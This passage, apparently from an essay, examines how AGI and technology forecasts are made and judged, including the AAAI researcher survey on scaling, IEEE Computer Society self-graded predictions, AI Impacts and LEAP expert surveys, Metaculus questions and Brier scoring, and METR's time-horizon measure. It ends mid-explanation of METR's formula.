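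Some results appear with the survey wording. 75% of those who answered agreed or strongly agreed with "The lack of rigor in evaluating AI systems is impeding AI research progress." This statement presupposes a lack of rigor, and people tend to agree with statements in questionnaires. A neutral question, such as how rigorous current evaluation is, might have given a lower figure. Similarly, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, but they did not have to say what they would give up for it.

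The item about scaling was one of at least four on AGI. In a short post on an AI safety forum, Van der Weij reports that 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. He took this as a sign that AGI is far from being a consensus goal. But the two figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had to choose one option, and someone who wants safe AGI could reasonably pick the first.

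The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that some 70% of respondents opposed halting AGI research until the resulting systems can be fully controlled, while 82% thought AGI systems should be in public hands even if private companies develop them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 52% held both views, since 70 and 82 add up to 52 more than 100. This majority would let companies do the research but not keep the resulting systems. "Public" could mean control by a government, an international body or shareholders drawn from the whole population, and respondents might have disagreed strongly about which.

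According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, the 70% majority either did not support a halt or believed that nobody could enforce one. People who would welcome a halt but expect other countries to ignore it therefore seem to count as opponents. They might change sides if governments found a reliable way to check compliance, unlike people who think the research should continue in any case.

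Only one of the five results discussed here, the one about scaling, concerns what will happen. The result about perception describes the present, and the other three concern what people should do. The evidence here for AAAI members' view of the long-range future therefore comes mainly from a single question.

### How many people answered

Respondents could skip topics. According to AAAI, slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodied AI. For two more topics, the number of respondents can be worked out from the published percentages. On ethics and safety, one answer received 76.25%, which is 61 out of 80. Since the survey had at most 475 participants, this percentage almost requires the number of respondents to be a multiple of 80. Another answer received 49.38%, which fits 79 out of 160 but no whole number out of 80. Ten of the twelve percentages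 for this topic fit 160 respondents, and the other two fit 159, as if one person had skipped those questions. The same method gives 167 respondents for AI agents.

The table shows what these numbers would mean for a result of 76%.

| Topic | Respondents | Share of the 475 | Sampling margin for a result of 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 475 | 100% | ±3.8 points |
| Reasoning | About 262 | 55% | ±5.2 points |
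| AI agents | 167 | 35% | ±6.5 points |
| Ethics and safety | 160 | 34% | ±6.6 points |
| Embodied AI | About 147 | 31% | ±6.9 points |

The margins come from the standard formula for a random sample,

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share who gave an answer and n the number of people who replied. For 76% of 475 people this is 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24/475), or 0.038. In about 95 of 100 random samples of that size, the result would fall within 3.8 points of the figure for the whole group from which the sample came.

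If AGI was an optional topic like the others, the 76% is probably based on fewer than 475 respondents. If it had the same turnout as ethics and safety, the 76% would represent about 122 of 160 respondents. Only about 30 of the 160 would come from corporate research if that group responded in proportion to its share of the full survey. The margin of error of 6.6 points would still leave a clear majority, so the smaller sample would not by itself overturn the finding.

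### Who chose to answer

The margins of error are calculated as if respondents were chosen at random, but people decided for themselves whether to answer, and that choice may be related to their opinions. Mackworth warns in his chapter that the respondents on embodied AI selected themselves and that readers should keep the resulting bias in mind.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the survey reached 4,000 people, roughly AAAI's membership in 2019, and half of them thought scaling unlikely to lead to AGI. If 18% of these 2,000 skeptics and 5.75% of the other 2,000 replied, AAAI would receive 360 skeptical answers and 115 others. The published result would be 360 out of 475, or 76%, although the membership was evenly split.

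The error could also go the other way. If 3,600 of the 4,000 people were skeptics and 10% of them replied, there would again be 360 skeptical answers. If just under 29% of the other 400 people replied, they would supply 115 answers. The result would again be 76%, even though 90% of the members were skeptical.

Both examples follow from one rule. Let k stand for how many times as likely a skeptic is to answer as someone who isn't a skeptic. Then

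odds among respondents = odds in the whole group × k,

where the odds are the number of skeptics divided by the number of everyone else. A result of 76% means odds of 76 to 24, or about 3.17, so dividing 3.17 by k gives the odds in the whole group.

| How many times as likely skeptics are to answer (k) | True share of skeptics behind a result of 76% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 1.5 | 68% |
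| 2 | 61% |
| 3.17 | 50% |

A larger survey would not solve this. With 4,750 respondents, the sampling margin would shrink to 1.2 points, but the result would still be 15 points too high if k stayed at 2.

Two smaller effects could combine to produce a k of more than 3, because people first decided whether to respond to the survey and then which topics to answer. If skeptics were 1.8 times as likely as others to respond and, among those who did, 1.8 times as likely to choose the questions on AGI, k would be 1.8 × 1.8, or 3.24.

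It is hard to tell which way the bias ran. Of the four topics with known respondent counts, reasoning attracted the most respondents, and 79% of them called it relevant to their own research. People who study methods for sound reasoning tend to think that language models lack something important, and they had good reason to take the survey. Employees of companies that train the largest models may have had less reason to take it, or may have preferred not to comment on their employer's strategy. But people excited about AGI may have been the most eager to answer questions about it.

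Most AAAI members probably did doubt that scaling would be enough, since only a strong and consistent bias could have produced a result of 76% if the true share were below half. The exact figure is much less reliable, and it is weak evidence about the views of AI researchers with no connection to AAAI. A small random sample would have been more informative. If AAAI had picked 100 members at random and followed up until 90 answered, and 68 of the 90 were skeptics, then between 68% and 78% of the 100 would be skeptics, whatever the other ten thought.

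### What 76% of respondents said

Even with a perfect sample, the answers would still need interpretation, because the question covered only one route to AGI and specified no date. A researcher who expected AGI by 2030 through some new method could answer "very unlikely", and so could one who expected it in 2200 or never. Safety-focused forecasters often ask for dates and probabilities in their surveys, so their results can't be compared directly with this one.

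The word "unlikely" also covers a wide range of probabilities. If everyone in the 76% gave scaling a chance between 0 and 50%, and everyone else gave it a chance between 50% and 100%, the average could be as low as 12% (0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0.5) or as high as 62% (0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1). The survey result is therefore compatible with respondents thinking, on average, that scaling is more likely than not to succeed.

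The hardest part of judging whether the 76% were right is deciding what counts as scaling up a current approach. By early 2025, leading AI systems were already more than networks trained on text. AAAI's chapter on factuality describes models that look up documents before answering, use calculators and planning programs, and have their answers checked against explicit rules. The chapter on reasoning discusses models that work through a problem at length before they answer, as well as systems that combine neural networks with logic. If a company one day built AGI from a very large neural network that reasoned for hours, wrote its own programs and checked its conclusions with a theorem prover, one respondent would say that current approaches had scaled after all, and another would say that the company had added what scaling lacked.

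Other survey items suggest what respondents thought was missing. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority did not expect neural networks alone to reach human-level intelligence. In AAAI's results on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. It isn't clear how to measure that half, since a system might use almost all its computing time on a neural network and still depend on a short symbolic program for every correct answer. On factuality, 73% rated research on new kinds of neural network important or very important, slightly more than for any other proposed remedy. These items support the claim that doubts about scaling were widespread among respondents, but they can't correct for self-selection because they come from the same survey.

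The panel accepted some survey results more readily than others. Only 37.4% of those who answered questions about reasoning thought a process must guarantee correct conclusions to count as reasoning. The chairs of the reasoning chapter, Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati, linked this to the recent focus on generative AI and suggested that researchers might need to communicate the importance of formal methods better. They may be right about the methods, but treating a low figure as a sign that respondents need more information and a high one as a sign that the community agrees applies different standards of evidence. Readers who see only the panel's summaries won't always notice the difference.

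### From the survey to the headlines

Reporters changed the finding in several ways. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models, as did The Decoder's headline, narrowing a doubt about everything researchers were then scaling to a doubt about one kind of system. TechSpot said the question was about adding more computing power and data to current models, which is close to the usual meaning of scaling but seems to leave out new training methods. Brookings, an American policy institute, cited the survey as evidence of doubt about systems that predict the next word in a sentence. That description fits a basic language model better than one also trained by trial and error to solve problems.

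The phrase "dead end" made a bigger difference. Landymore used it in the headline of *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* too. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the finding to "a panel of hundreds", although the panel had 25 members and the hundreds had only filled in a questionnaire. A method can fall short of AGI without being a dead end or the wrong path, because it can still be worth a great deal of money or supply most of the parts for a system that does reach AGI.

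Live Science also said that most respondents believed money would not get companies out of the dead end. It attributed the 79% agreement that perception and reality differ to several developments, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's success with a cheaper model. The percentages don't support these claims, since respondents could agree that perception and reality differ without thinking DeepSeek was a reason.

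Much of the argument in these articles came from Russell, who helped write the report. He told Live Science that gains from scaling had been incremental and expensive since soon after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and that companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. He also gave a technical reason, which was that current systems are large feedforward circuits that pass information through a fixed series of steps from input to output. A short program with a loop can multiply numbers of any length because it repeats the same step as often as necessary. A fixed circuit has no loop, so it needs more parts for longer numbers, and if it has learned from examples, it may have no correct procedure for cases it hasn't seen. Russell thought this was why ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs.

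This is a better argument than the survey percentage because others can examine and test it. It applies most clearly to a model that has to answer in one pass. A model that writes down intermediate results and reads them back uses the same circuit repeatedly, which works somewhat like a loop. Live Science noted that such reasoning models gave more accurate answers than their predecessors. It would take experiments rather than a poll to determine whether they learn general procedures or still learn a patchwork of special cases.

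Thomas Dietterich, another panel member, was less pessimistic about business. He told the same outlet that big technological advances had taken 10 to 20 years to bring large returns. He expected many generative AI start-ups to fail and some to be "wildly successful", though he did not know which.

Fortune (2025) compared the survey with predictions from the heads of two AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AGI could come as early as 2026. The article noted that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing. It also cited Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who held that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models, and it reported that most academics in the field appeared to agree with him. The comparison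 is useful, but the two sides were partly answering different questions, since Amodei was predicting when AGI might arrive and AAAI had asked whether scaling would produce it. His forecast conflicts with the majority's view only if AGI has to come from scaling alone, and companies are also looking for new methods.

The 76% also isn't reassurance about safety. Russell doubted that scaling would work and, in the same report, helped set out the argument that machines more capable than people could take control. These positions are consistent because the argument concerns what very capable systems would do, however people build them. Someone who expects AGI to need a new idea may even worry more than someone who expects steady progress, since nobody can measure how close researchers are to finding that idea.

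### The recorded discussions

AAAI continued the exercise with video discussions of selected chapters. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) introduced the first, on AGI, in December. Rossi moderated, and the speakers were Hoos, a specialist in automated reasoning; Horvitz, co-chair of the 2008–2009 panel; and Russell, one of the best-known critics of the field's approach to safety. Discussions of perception and reality, and of reasoning, followed in the first two weeks of January 2026. AAAI also brought in practitioners from outside the report team. Underline's page for the webinars lists six sessions with 16 speakers.

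In the discussions, panel members could respond to systems newer than the report, but the views of a few speakers chosen by the organizers can't show whether the wider membership has changed its mind. AAAI may return to the subject, since Ellison told Association Adviser in May 2026 that the society planned to add chapters to the report in the coming months.

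## Technology predictions that are graded afterwards

A team at the IEEE Computer Society regularly grades its own predictions one by one, which none of the panels or roadmap authors described so far did. It publishes a list of technologies around the start of the year, with a letter grade for how well it expects each to do, and grades them again toward the end of the year. Dejan Milojicic, a computer scientist at Hewlett Packard Labs who was the society's president in 2014, has led the work for more than a decade.

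### The 2014 report on 2022

The team's most ambitious project was an eight-year forecast. *IEEE CS 2022 Report* (Alkhatib, Faraboschi and colleagues, 2014) described 23 technologies that could change the computer industry by 2022, including cloud computing, 3D printing and machine learning. The nine authors spoke twice by phone, brainstormed at a meeting in Seattle, trimmed the list and took two or three technologies each. For every technology, they covered the state of the art, the challenges, where they thought it would go and what it might disrupt. They also combined the 23 technologies in a scenario called "seamless intelligence", in which people who could afford the latest devices would have computing help everywhere by 2022.

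*IEEE Computer Society 2022 Report* (Milojicic, 2014) summarized the entries for the society's website. Milojicic wrote that machine learning played an increasingly important role in tasks such as ranking search results and recommending products, which was a description of 2014 rather than a prediction. Other entries were almost certain to come true, such as the forecast that cloud computing would be "more entrenched" by 2022. One of the riskier forecasts was that replacements for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, would cause a "tectonic shift" in hardware and software, but DRAM was still standard in 2022. The society now invites readers of the summary to see how accurate the predictions were, but does not grade them there.

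Senior members of the society also answered a survey, which received 784 usable replies, a response rate of 18.3%. *What Will 2022 Look Like?* (Alkhatib, Faraboschi and colleagues, 2015) treats the replies as support for the report. Members rated 11 possible disruptors and gave the highest ratings to the use of robots as labor and to 3D printing. Machine learning was not one of the 11, so the survey could not show whether members expected it to be disruptive. ChatGPT was released in 2022, the year the report was about. When the report came out, a reporter for Vice noted that it contained no singularity and no "post-human artificial intelligence".

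### How the team chooses and rates technologies

*Technology Predictions 2025* (Abedi, Amin and colleagues, 2025) describes the more formal procedure behind the yearly predictions. The team had grown from 12 members in 2021 to 54, including six of the nine people who wrote the 2014 report. Twenty-five members worked in industry and 23 at universities. One worked at Meta, but none listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an employer.

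Each member could propose up to two predictions, and together they proposed 88. Every member then had 16 votes to give to 16 different technologies. Voting and some merging reduced the list to 22, and in a second round members rated each technology on five attributes.

| Attribute | Scale | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology success in 2025 | A+ to F- | Highest: deployment of large language models, A- |
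| Impact on humanity | A+ to F- | Highest: AI-assisted drug discovery, A |
| Market adoption in 2025 | A+ to F- | Highest: deployment of large language models, A/B |
| Maturity in 2025 | Six stages, from "very early" to "commercialization" | Highest: drone adoption, reported as a B |
| Time to commercial adoption | 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 years | Shortest: large language models, 2.54 years; longest: brain-computer interfaces, 9.60 years |

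The team expressed its confidence using the standard deviation of the votes, a measure of how widely they were spread. It also calculated correlations between the attributes and treated high ones as a sign of bias. In 2023 the correlations among success, maturity and market adoption were between 0.88 and 0.94, so three of the five ratings contained nearly the same information. This may reflect bias, or technologies that succeed may also tend to mature and sell. Abedi and colleagues wrote that they "tweaked and optimized" at the end of the procedure, but they did not explain how.

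By January 2025, companies had been selling access to large language models for years, but nobody could answer "already" because the shortest option on the time scale was one year.

### The latest edition

For 2026 the team grew again, to 114 experts. NISO's *IEEE Releases Tech Predictions for 2026* (2026), a notice from an American standards organization, counts 26 predictions and describes most of them as related to AI. IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE Reveals 2026 Predictions for Top Technology Trends* (2026) highlights three:

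- AI agents will become standard in business and eliminate repetitive, routine work.
- AI will run the future power grid, which will become predictive and increasingly autonomous.
- Interfaces between AI and the body will read biological signals continuously, so that therapies can change in real time.

The list also covers AI in physical machines and "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want in ordinary language and an AI system writes it. On its download page, *The 2026 AI Shift*, the IEEE Computer Society calls the 26 technologies "destined to lead the market". This advertising shows that the society also uses the predictions to attract readers, and a forecast that mostly doubted the technologies would be poor publicity.

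The prediction about agents will be hard to grade. "Standard" could mean that half of all companies use at least one agent, or that nearly every office worker does. The prediction will almost certainly fail if "eliminate" means that no routine work remains, but it was already true when the team published it if the word only means that agents do some routine work.

### What the overall grades measure

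The first scorecard covered 2016, and the team gave itself a B+. "Everyone loves to predict the future of technology," Milojicic said, but people seldom get to hold the forecasters accountable (IEEE Computer Society, 2016). The predictions for 2017 and 2018 earned an A- and a B (IEEE Computer Society, 2018), followed by another B (IEEE Computer Society, 2019). The grade fell to B- for 2020 (IEEE Computer Society, *IEEE CS Grades 2020 Technology Predictions Gets a B-*, 2020) and stayed there for 2021 (CIO Influence, *Computing Experts Release Scorecard for IEEE Computer Society’s 2021 Tech Predictions*). It was B/C for 2022 (IEEE Computer Society, 2022), then rose to A/B for 2023 and A for 2024.

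The grade seems to have changed its meaning after 2022, so the better grades since then may not mean that the team became much better at forecasting. For 2022, the IEEE Computer Society explained that NFTs, tradable digital certificates of ownership, had lowered the result the most because the technology's advancement earned only a D+. That D+ measured the progress of NFTs rather than the accuracy of the forecast, which would have been perfect if the team had predicted a D+ in January.

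The 2024 grade compares the January ratings with the later ones, which is a better method. In IEEE Computer Society's *Success in the Rear View* (2024), Milojicic justified the A by saying that 20 of 21 predictions had varied by less than one standard deviation. He presumably meant the standard deviation of the members' votes, and if so, the test is very easy to pass. Suppose the votes on some technology have a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the usual American scale, where a B is worth 3 points and a C+ 2.3. Its rating could then fall from B to C+, a drop of 0.7, and still count as a correct prediction. But the team had 46 members that year, so the typical random error in their average vote would be only 0.8/√46, or about 0.12 points, and a drop of 0.7 would be a real change in the team's opinion.

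Vague wording also makes a prediction less likely to be graded as a miss, because members understand it in different ways, their votes spread out, and the standard deviation grows.

The January grades didn't commit the team to much either, since 17 of the 21 that the IEEE Computer Society (2024) published were between C+ and B. Someone who knew nothing about the technologies could have given them all a B- and been within 0.4 points of the team's forecast for those 17.

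The society published the 2024 scorecard on October 9, with almost a quarter of the year left. The team lowered its rating for managing misinformation more than any other, citing the "forthcoming elections" as one reason, but it graded the year's work against misinformation before the US presidential election. IEEE (2025) promised a scorecard for the 2025 predictions later that year, but the society doesn't seem to have published one.

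### One prediction from wording to grade

The IEEE Computer Society's *Technology Predictions for 2023 Released* (January 2023) ranked AGI 15th of 19 technologies, with a grade of C+. It predicted that advances in AI "will lead to AGI systems" able to understand or learn any intellectual task that people can perform. That definition of AGI is demanding, and the prediction gives no date for meeting it, although the society introduced the whole list as trends "predicted to reach adoption in 2023".

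In December the IEEE Computer Society (2023) reported that AGI had exceeded its original rating by more than any other technology. It attributed this to progress in generative AI and consumers' growing access to it. An outsider with the same evidence could have graded the predictions very differently.

| How the grader understands the prediction | Evidence at the end of 2023 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
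| A system that can learn any intellectual task will exist in 2023 | No such system existed | F |
| Such a system will exist someday | One year's events can't settle this | None |
| AI will become noticeably more general in 2023 | Chatbots could write essays, answer exam questions and produce computer code | A |

The team must have used something close to the third reading. Under the first, AGI could not have counted as a success, since AAAI was still asking researchers in 2025 what might eventually produce it. An outsider and a team member could agree about everything AI systems did in 2023 and still disagree about the grade, because the January wording includes no grading criteria.

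A threshold would have prevented this. The team could have predicted, for example, that by December 31, 2023 a single AI system would learn each of 50 listed office jobs as well as a newly trained employee, as judged by three employers per job. Anyone could then have seen that the prediction was wrong. If the team had also given a probability, a formula could have scored the forecast without further judgment.

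Generative AI was seventh on the same list, with a B-. The team predicted that people would use it "more and more" over the next few years. By December it had the highest rating for advancement and was the only technology the team considered broadly adopted. An outsider might criticize the forecast, because ChatGPT had been available for seven weeks when the list came out and the team still ranked augmented reality and open hardware higher. Milojicic acknowledged that the growth of generative AI was one of the year's biggest departures from the predictions.

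### When forecasters grade themselves

The society's two announcements for 2023 list the same 36 people as forecasters and as graders. They know the technologies and what they meant by each entry, which helps them grade. They also give bad marks, such as the D+ for NFTs, and the 2021 scorecard, which eeNews Europe reprinted, reports "little progress" toward trustworthy and explainable systems.

But people can misremember what they meant by a prediction. Someone who wrote a hopeful sentence about AGI in January and then watched chatbots improve all year may sincerely believe the sentence was about chatbots. An outside grader has no such memory and would have to ask for the grading rule. The team also added two stages of maturity, "Unsuccessful" and "Broad Adoption", while preparing the 2022 scorecard, so members could not have predicted either in January. The 2025 scale again had no stage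 for failure.

Outsiders can do some of the checking. Graffius (2025) revisited the top five technologies on the 2024 list in *Top Predictions of 2024, Tested in 2025*. Checking the top five can show whether the favored technologies did well, but not whether they did better than those near the bottom, which would require checking the whole list.

### What the method adds and leaves out

The advantage of graded predictions over panels and roadmaps is frequent feedback on named technologies. A group that predicts success for NFTs or the metaverse has to discuss within a year why they disappointed, whereas AI100's panels wait five years and answer broader questions. The team also acts on the feedback. In January 2024, it moved generative AI to the top of its list with a grade of A/B.

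One year of feedback can be misleading, though. Detecting and correcting disinformation ranked last in the predictions for 2023, with a C/D, but then made the third-largest climb of the year. The team gave the related subject of misinformation management a B for 2024, but it had the largest fall that year. The team gave it another B for 2025.

The team discusses AGI in these documents but uses the term loosely. In 2024 and 2025 it sorted its predictions into three "megatrends", one of which was AGI, and it placed 12 of the 22 technologies for 2025 in that group. Abedi and colleagues wrote that AGI is "increasingly more applied to almost any other technology", as if it already existed. The January 2024 list had no entry for AGI, only one for "Next Generation AI", which the team expected to be more advanced than current AI, but the October scorecard discussed AGI anyway. In none of these passages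 did the team forecast when AGI would arrive.

The documents also mention risks. Alkhatib and colleagues warned about lost privacy, militarization and worldwide surveillance, the 2025 list includes cyberwarfare and misinformation, and a slide on AI agents mentions the risk that agents develop "their own logic". But no entry from 2023 to 2025 is about people losing control of AI or AI causing a catastrophe, and the ratings make such a forecast hard to express. In 2024 the team lowered its rating of generative AI's impact on humanity because the technology might do harm as well as good. A single grade therefore combines the size of an effect with whether it is welcome, so a technology with huge benefits and a small chance of disaster could get the same C as one that hardly matters.

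The only long-range part of the method is the estimate of time to commercial adoption. Members can answer 15 years at most, so a member who thought a technology was 40 years away would have to understate it. The longest average estimate for any technology was 11.1 years in 2023 and 9.6 in 2025. The 2023 scorecard compared January and December ratings for success, impact, maturity and market adoption, but not for time to adoption. Others could still grade those estimates later, if they can work out what the team meant by "commercial adoption". In January 2025, the team estimated that autonomous driving was 4.83 years from commercial adoption, although driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in several American cities.

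## How safety-focused forecasters work

Unlike the IEEE Computer Society's team, people who forecast AI because they worry about severe risks try to estimate when AGI will arrive and how likely a disaster is. They use the date to work out which precautions there is still time for, and the probability to help judge which are worth taking. They base these estimates on surveys, forecasting platforms, measured trends, and models of AI progress.

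Some of the organizations that produce these numbers are safety-focused. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, METR tests what AI systems can do, and the AI Futures Project writes scenarios and builds models, all largely out of concern about severe risks. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies forecasting in general, and Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events on many topics, including elections and epidemics. Safety-focused forecasters and people who don't share their worries use figures from both.

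### Asking AI researchers

AI Impacts has run its survey four times since 2016. For the latest edition, it invited researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals, including AAAI's conference. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organizers emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. They kept 1,580 respondents after removing people they had invited by mistake. The respondents answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

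The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. Respondents ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They judge what is feasible, so HLMI could exist before any company used it. They also assume that science continues without major disruption, so their answers leave out the chance that a war or a ban stops research.

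AI Impacts asks some respondents how likely HLMI is within each of three periods, and asks others how many years it will take for the chance to reach each of three levels. Either way, each respondent supplies three points on a curve of probability over time. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's points and combine the curves into one. Both steps require judgment. For example, if three respondents give HLMI a 95%, 45% and 40% chance of existing by 2040, the average is 60%. The averaged curve therefore passes 50% before 2040, although two of the three individual curves reach 50% only after 2040.

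Portfolio gives the year in which the chance of HLMI reaches 50% as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest edition. Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The release of ChatGPT between them is the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also went from two publication venues to six in 2023, according to its methods *FAQ*, so the two groups of respondents were not quite comparable.

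The AI Impacts survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the 50% year was 2098, 56 years later than for HLMI. The gap makes little logical sense, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job. The organizers don't know why the gap is so large. It was 69 years in the 2023 edition. Respondents may find it easier to think of obstacles when they picture a surgeon or a judge than when they think about "tasks". The choice of question moves the date about three times as far as eight years of AI progress did, so a forecaster who cites 2042 without mentioning 2098 leaves out a large part of the uncertainty.

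The sample has weaknesses too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts suspects that it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. As with AAAI's member survey, it is hard to tell in which direction the results are biased. But AI Impacts started from a list of named researchers, so it can compare those who replied with those who didn't. In 2023, it found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

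AI Impacts also asks how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer in the latest survey was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Journalists tend to leave out this spread. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about the 2023 survey as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

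People who give a high estimate of extinction risk don't necessarily favor a slowdown or worry about extinction most. In the latest survey, 34% of respondents would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another 34% if it developed more slowly. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words.

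### The LEAP panel

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. According to FRI's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), they include over 300 experts, among them computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry, 20 of whom worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The others did very well in an online geopolitics tournament.

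In the survey of April and May 2026, FRI asked when AGI would arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
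- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

A footnote in the same article words the definition differently and refers to "top human performance", which is a higher standard.

Measuring every occupation would be impractical, so FRI will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

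News stories often leave out the assumption that AGI will arrive this century, which makes the experts' forecast sound earlier than it is. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 in that case, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' figures of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065. Their unconditional median year is therefore around 2057.

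LEAP's experts gave a later date for AGI than AI Impacts' respondents did, even though LEAP's definition is easier to meet in most respects and its experts answered 16 months later, after a period of rapid progress. LEAP doesn't require AGI to do physical work or beat people on every task. The later date may be partly because LEAP requires a product on the market and agreement among colleagues, while AI Impacts requires only that the technology be feasible.

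Because LEAP's members stay on the panel, FRI can tell whether people have changed their minds, which AI100 can't do with its changing panels. In 2025 and 2026, FRI asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity as an example of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one.

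FRI misreported the results of one of its first questions, which described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI wins literary prizes, does years of research in days and outcompetes any human software engineer. FRI reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that FRI had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest to reality.

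The reader had two objections. A scenario can be the closest of three without having come true. And a share of votes isn't a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, 28% the slow one and 49% the moderate one would see practically no chance of the rapid scenario getting the most votes. The expected share and the probability coincide only if the panel will be unanimous. For example, an expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that nobody will, expects an average share of 23%. FRI accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage in terms of panelists' choices, but its 23% figure still doesn't measure how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

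### Forecasting platforms and the Brier score

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. Users enter a probability for an event, or a curve of probabilities for a date, and can change it until the question closes. For a yes-or-no question, the site combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones, so the combined forecast can change within hours of news. An annual survey can't do that, but its organizers know who answered, whereas Metaculus users are self-selected.

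The site's greatest strength is its detailed resolution criteria. Its long-running question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a conversation test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots
- correctly interpret at least 90% of a set of ambiguous sentences like Selman's example of the ball and the Styrofoam table
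- do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

A second question uses harder tests, including assembling a complicated model car and holding a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose the machine.

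These rules are far clearer than an entry that reads "AI will lead to AGI systems", but they make the answer depend on four particular tests. If a company automated most office work with a system that had never played *Montezuma's Revenge*, the question would stay open. The Loebner Prize is no longer held, so someone will have to decide what would have won it. Readers who see only the date in a headline are likely to imagine a much more capable system than the tests require.

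Once a question has an answer, others can score the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives one event an 80% chance and it happens, and another a 30% chance and it doesn't. The scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the average is 0.065. Someone who said 50% both times would average 0.25.

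The squaring is there for a reason. If a person believes that an event has probability p but states q, the score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so can expect 0.21. By exaggerating to 90%, they can expect 0.25. People who want a good score therefore do best by saying what they think. Metaculus ranks its users mainly by a logarithmic rule, which has the same property and punishes confident mistakes even more.

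Scores are less helpful for the long-range questions that matter most here, because a forecast about 2050 can't be scored for a long time. Readers have to judge forecasters by their record on shorter-range questions instead. The tournaments that identified superforecasters mostly covered geopolitical events that would be settled within months. Doing well in them shows care with evidence and probabilities, but it is only indirect evidence that someone can predict when a new technology will arrive.

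### METR's time horizon

METR measures what AI systems can do now and how fast this is changing. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI model. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail more often on long ones. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

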